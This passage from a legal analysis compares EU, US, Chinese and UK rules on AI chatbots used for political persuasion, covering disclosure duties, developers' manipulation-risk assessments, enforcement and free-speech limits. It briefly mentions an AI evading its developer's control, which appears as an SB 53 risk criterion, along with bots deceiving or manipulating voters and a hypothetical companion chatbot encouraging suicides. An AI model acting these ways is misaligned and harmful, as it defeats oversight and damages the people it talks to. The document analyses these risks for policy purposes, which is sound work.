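Three of the transparency duties in Article 50 of the Act affect text. They apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, delayed one of them by four months for existing systems.

| Duty | Who has to comply | Start |
|---|---|---|
| Tell people that they are interacting with an AI (Article 50(1)) | The provider of the system | 2 August 2026 |
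| Put machine-readable marks in generated content, including text (Article 50(2)) | The provider of the system | 2 August 2026, or 2 December for systems already on the market |
| Label AI-written text published to inform the public on matters of public interest (Article 50(4)) | The deployer | 2 August 2026 |

A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and supplies it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses a system under its own authority. If a vendor sells a campaign a texting bot under the vendor's brand, the vendor is the provider and the campaign is the deployer. The vendor therefore has the duty to tell voters about the AI, even if it is outside the EU or built the bot on an open model. A political party that commissions a bot and runs it under the party's name is itself a provider.

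The European Commission says people must be told they are dealing with an AI no later than the first interaction, and that a line in the terms and conditions or a vague word such as "assistant" is not enough. An AI agent must also disclose on whose behalf it is acting. CBS News tried a demonstration bot from Convos that opened with "I'm an Agent from the Trump 2024 team" and called itself "a digital assistant" when the reporter asked if it was a campaign worker. The bot named the campaign but never plainly said that it was an AI, so the same wording would probably not meet the Commission's standard if sent to voters in the EU.

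One notice is usually enough. The Commission expects reminders in riskier situations, such as long conversations in which a user may show distress or form an attachment, and it wants the system to say that it is an AI whenever someone asks. The woman who told Vector's bot about her parents' racism had already been texting for at least half an hour, so a conversation like hers would be a good candidate for a reminder. A vendor can avoid the duty if people properly review each AI reply, send it themselves and remain the voter's real correspondents. Having a second bot check the first one's answers, as Vector does, would not count. The exception for obvious AI is also narrow. It covers only situations in which an average member of the audience would have almost no doubt that they were dealing with an AI, and people who know that chatbots exist may still fail to recognise one.

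The duty to label published text is easier to avoid. Text counts as published when a fairly large and indeterminate number of unrelated people can read it. That covers an AI-written article or a post on a public page, but not private correspondence or a summary that a chatbot gives only to the user who requested it. Even published text needs no label if someone has reviewed its substance, including the facts, and a person or organisation takes editorial responsibility for it. A quick spelling check does not count as a review. A party newspaper can therefore print AI-written attacks on its opponents without a label if an editor checks them and takes editorial responsibility for them. People who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes need not label their posts, but this exemption does not cover volunteers working under a campaign's authority.

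These guidelines do not bind anyone. The Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on what the Act means.

### Assessing the model

The third question is what the law requires of the model's developer, which may know nothing about a given campaign. Article 55 of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to assess and mitigate that risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

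The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* offers developers one way to comply. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues (2025) led the drafting of its chapter on safety and security. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the chapter names four risks that developers always have to assess, including harmful manipulation. The code describes harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's beliefs or behaviour by targeting large populations or powerful decision-makers through persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. It emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect.

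Unlike Article 5, this definition includes beliefs as well as behaviour, doesn't require an identifiable victim, and covers persuasion even without deception. A small effect on many people therefore falls within the assessment, though it would rarely violate the ban. The remedy also differs, because a developer has to estimate the risk, decide whether it is acceptable and, if it isn't, keep reducing and reassessing it until it is. None of this makes a particular political message unlawful.

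The code is voluntary, and the European Parliament and Council describe the legal effect of such codes as limited. Following it does not create a presumption that a developer has obeyed the Act. A developer that refuses to sign, as Meta did, still has the duties in Article 55 and must show another adequate way of meeting them. The category already appears in developers' own frameworks, including OpenAI's, but neither those frameworks nor the code gives a number for how large an effect on people would be unacceptable.

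### Who can enforce the EU rules

The Commission can enforce the duties of general-purpose model developers through its AI Office. Those duties began in August 2025, but the power to fine came a year later, on 2 August 2026. *Entry into force, application dates and transitional provisions*, an unofficial copy of the amended timetable, excludes Article 101, which contains the fines, from the 2025 start, so the general date applies. The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Commission can also demand information, test a model and order a developer to reduce a risk.

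The July amendments divide supervision of the systems built on those models between the AI Office and national authorities. The AI Office alone supervises most systems built by the same company as their model, such as ChatGPT, and systems that form part of a very large online platform or search engine. National authorities supervise most others. A vendor that builds a campaign bot on another company's model would normally answer to a national authority, while the model's developer answers to the AI Office. If a national authority suspects a breach by a company under the AI Office's supervision, it can ask the Office to act, and the Office has four months to say whether it will. Fines can reach 7% of turnover or €35 million for breaking the bans, and 3% or €15 million for breaking the transparency rules.

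Two other EU laws apply to some text whether a person or an AI wrote it. The Digital Services Act requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess systemic risks, including effects on elections and public debate. These assessments cover a large group of fake accounts on a major social network, but not ordinary text messages. When an AI system is built into one of these platforms, the European Parliament and Council make the platform's existing risk assessment the starting point for supervision under the AI Act, which should save companies from doing the same analysis twice.

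The regulation on political advertising, fully in force since October 2025, requires political ads to be labelled as such and to name their sponsor. It covers messages that a party prepares in-house, so it probably covers a party's chatbot. When targeting online ads, a party may use people's personal data only if they explicitly consented to that use, and may not profile them by political opinion. A vendor's score of how much each voter likes a candidate is data about political opinions, which EU data protection law strictly protects. A European campaign that copied Convos' scoring might therefore find the scores harder to justify than the chatbot conversations.

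### Could persuasion count as catastrophic in California?

The United States has no federal law like the AI Act. The nearest thing to the EU's duty to assess models is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, which took effect in January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. A risk qualifies only if a model could materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, in a single incident. The numbers are well known, but the statute also restricts what the model has to be doing at the time:

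- giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- acting without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack, or in conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it
- evading the control of its developer or user

Swinging an election satisfies none of these, whatever its consequences. Mass fraud is the most likely to qualify, because the statute counts theft by false pretence as theft. But the loss would have to come from a single incident, and the AI would have to act without meaningful human oversight. If a criminal gang writes the prompts and watches the results, the scam could cause more than $1 billion in losses and still fall outside this part of the definition. The statute is therefore least likely to cover influence that people direct, which is the most familiar kind of persuasion risk.

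Deaths raise similar difficulties. Suppose a companion chatbot encouraged 60 users to kill themselves over a year. For the law to cover these deaths, a court would have to treat them as a single incident and the conversations as equivalent to one of the listed crimes. A court could do so, but neither is a natural reading. Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53. These are capped at $1 million per violation and apply to failures to publish, report or follow a framework. The statute does not give a deceived voter or a fraud victim a right to sue.

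### Campaign bots in the American states

Since 2019, California has prohibited using bots online to influence a vote or a sale through deception. The law applies when a bot's operator intends to mislead someone in California about the bot's artificial identity in order to knowingly deceive them about the content of the communication. Operators who clearly disclose that they are using a bot are not liable under the law.

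An operator who doesn't disclose the use of AI breaks the law only if they also intend to deceive people about the content. The law defines "online" as public-facing websites, applications and social networks, so an ordinary text message may not count. A 2024 law requires notices on some AI-generated political ads, but it covers only images, audio and video.

CBS News reports that campaigns in most states have no duty to tell voters when they are texting with AI. More than 20 states have passed laws on AI in elections, but these mainly target deepfakes, which are realistic fake images, recordings or videos. Some state chatbot laws cover text, but they apply to business. Maine, for example, requires a notice when a chatbot used in trade or commerce could mislead a reasonable consumer into thinking it is human. That law may not cover campaigns, because asking for votes is not obviously trade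 or commerce.

### Federal rules on calls and texts

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991 matters more to campaign texting than most AI laws do. It requires consent before anyone uses an automatic dialling system, or an artificial or prerecorded voice, to call a mobile phone. In February 2024, after a robocall in New Hampshire imitated President Biden, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) ruled that AI-generated voices count as artificial. The ruling does not cover written messages.

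The rule on dialling systems can cover texts, and damages are $500 per message, or up to $1,500 if the violation is wilful. A firm that sent three million unlawful texts would face claims of at least $1.5 billion. But in *Facebook v. Duguid* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the rule covers only systems that use a random or sequential number generator, which a campaign texting named people from the voter file generally does not use. The do-not-call list does not cover these texts either, because it applies to commercial solicitation.

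Since the Supreme Court's decision in *McLaughlin Chiropractic v. McKesson* (2025), federal trial courts no longer have to accept the FCC's reading of the Telephone Consumer Protection Act of 1991. They could read the law more broadly or more narrowly than the FCC does, so a vendor's legal position may vary from one court to another. Federal election law also forbids a candidate's agents from fraudulently posing as another candidate or party in a way that damages them. A bot that truthfully names its own campaign does not break this rule.

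### China and the United Kingdom

China regulates how chatbots interact with users more directly than the EU or the US. Its rules on human-like interaction services took effect on 15 July 2026. The Cyberspace Administration of China's December 2025 draft covered services that simulate a human personality and interact emotionally with the public. It prohibited emotional manipulation that harms users' mental health, and the use of algorithmic manipulation, misleading information or "emotional traps" to induce unreasonable decisions. It also required providers to tell users clearly that they are talking to an AI and to remind them to take a break after two hours of continuous use. Separate rules have required labels on AI-generated content, including text, since September 2025.

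The draft's ban on inducing unreasonable decisions would cover much that Article 5 misses, because it does not require significant harm. It would also let officials decide which decisions are unreasonable. The draft also prohibited content that endangers national security or spreads rumours, categories that Chinese authorities have long used against critics. The same test could do great damage in a law on political debate, even though it looks protective in a law on companion apps.

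The United Kingdom has no general AI statute and no legal duty on developers to assess persuasion. The AI Security Institute studies persuasion through experimental research and cooperation with companies. Older laws cover parts of the problem. The Online Safety Act requires platforms to deal with illegal content, including foreign interference. The Elections Act 2022 requires the promoter's name to appear on much digital campaign material, but does not require disclosure of whether AI wrote it. It is also an offence to make a false statement of fact about a candidate's personal character or conduct, unless the speaker had reasonable grounds to believe it.

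The strictest British rule for a texting campaign comes from privacy law. The Information Commissioner's Office treats promotion by political parties as direct marketing, so a party usually needs a person's consent before texting them. If a British version of Vector's operation sent millions of opening texts to people who had not agreed to receive them, those texts would probably break the law, whether or not a chatbot later replied to anyone.

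### One case under three sets of rules

Suppose an AI agent texts voters on behalf of a candidate. It names the campaign and makes only true claims, but it leaves out anything that favours the opponent. It doesn't say that it is an AI or claim to be human, and nobody asks. A vendor built the agent on another company's model.

| Question | EU | California | A state without a disclosure law |
|---|---|---|---|
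| Is it forbidden? | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Must someone disclose the AI? | Yes, the vendor | Probably not | No |
| Must the model's developer assess the risk? | Yes, if the model has systemic risk | Not for this kind of persuasion | No |
| Who could act? | A national authority against the vendor, the AI Office against the developer | State authorities, if the texts omit the sponsor's name | Mainly private parties, if the dialling broke federal law |

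In the EU, a regulator might call the failure to disclose the AI a deceptive technique. It would still struggle to show that the other conditions of Article 5 were met, because a voter who reads true claims from a named campaign can usually tell that they are one-sided, and changing her vote does not normally harm her health or finances. The breach of Article 50(1) is much clearer and doesn't depend on whether any votes changed.

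EU law is harder to apply if the vendor's bot discloses that it is an AI and the campaign removes the notice. Article 50(1) applies to providers, so the authority has the strongest case against the campaign if the campaign has become one, for instance by retraining the system and running it under its own name. Otherwise the authority may have to ask whether the vendor should have made the notice so easy to remove. The campaign would also have to follow the rules on political advertising and personal data.

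California's bot law does not apply, for at least two reasons. The claims are true, which makes it hard to show an intent to deceive voters about the content, and a text message may not count as "online". The law would probably apply if the agent worked through the campaign's website, told a voter it was a volunteer from her street and gave her a false account of the opponent's record. California also requires mass campaign texts to name the committee behind them, but those rules concern who paid for the texts.

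In a state without a disclosure law, the campaign is probably acting lawfully if it follows the federal rules on dialling. The voter's best protection is to ask whether she is talking to a machine. A false answer might have no specific legal consequence, but it could support a claim if the agent also lied to obtain money.

### Small effects and lawful speech

A law that requires proof of serious harm to an individual will not cover a persuader who affects many people slightly. If a deceptive chatbot switches one vote in 1,000 among 10 million voters from one candidate to another, it shifts the margin between them by 20,000 votes. That may change who wins, yet no single voter has suffered significant harm, and none can show that she would have voted differently without the chatbot, since each had only a small chance of being among those who switched.

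Dropping the harm requirement and banning the influence itself would prohibit much ordinary politics. Campaigns select favourable facts, appeal to fear and hope, and try to change large numbers of votes. A rule against one-sided AI messages would prohibit a tenants' group from using a chatbot to make a case it could legally print on a leaflet. It would also let the government in office decide which arguments were too one-sided, a power that is most dangerous just before an election.

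American courts are especially hostile to rules restricting AI persuasion. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012), the Supreme Court refused to treat false statements as a general exception to First Amendment protection. True but selective political claims have a stronger case for protection than false ones. In August 2025, a federal judge struck down a California law against deceptive AI-generated election content because he found that it restricted speech too broadly. That law targeted deepfakes, so a ban on persuasive text without fakery would be even harder to defend.

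The law is less settled on whether a company's chatbot is protected too. In May 2025, in a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had used Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that the chatbot's output was speech. Her decision does little to support a ban on campaign bots, because a campaign is a human speaker that uses software to deliver its message, and voters have an interest in receiving it.

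Disclosure rules are easier to defend, but courts don't always uphold them. The Supreme Court upheld sponsor disclaimers on election ads in *Citizens United* (2010), but in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995) it protected a woman who handed out anonymous leaflets. A bot can say "I am an AI" without revealing who is behind it, so requiring that statement burdens anonymous speech less than a duty to name the sponsor, which many campaigns already accept. A duty to disclose the bot's purpose and instructions would probably protect voters better, judging by the experiments on labels, but it would face a stronger legal challenge because it compels more speech.

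European law gives legislators more room to restrict political speech. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights narrowly upheld a British ban on paid political advertising on television and radio, partly because the ban applied to everyone equally and left other media available. A similar argument could support a ban on undisclosed political bots. The argument would be weaker for a ban on all AI persuasion, which would close a far larger share of the channels that small groups can afford.

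Even rules that only require transparency can reduce lawful speech. Google and Meta stopped selling political ads in the EU in 2025, blaming the new advertising regulation. New candidates probably lose more from the withdrawal of these ads than large parties do, as with bans on AI campaigning. If the duties on chatbots become as heavy, model suppliers may exclude all political customers, as OpenAI largely does already.

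The better approach to small effects is to require developers to test their models and vendors to disclose their bots, and to reserve bans for deception and serious harm. Neither duty requires a court to judge individual messages, and neither would stop a campaign from winning votes with true but one-sided claims, which its opponents remain free to answer.
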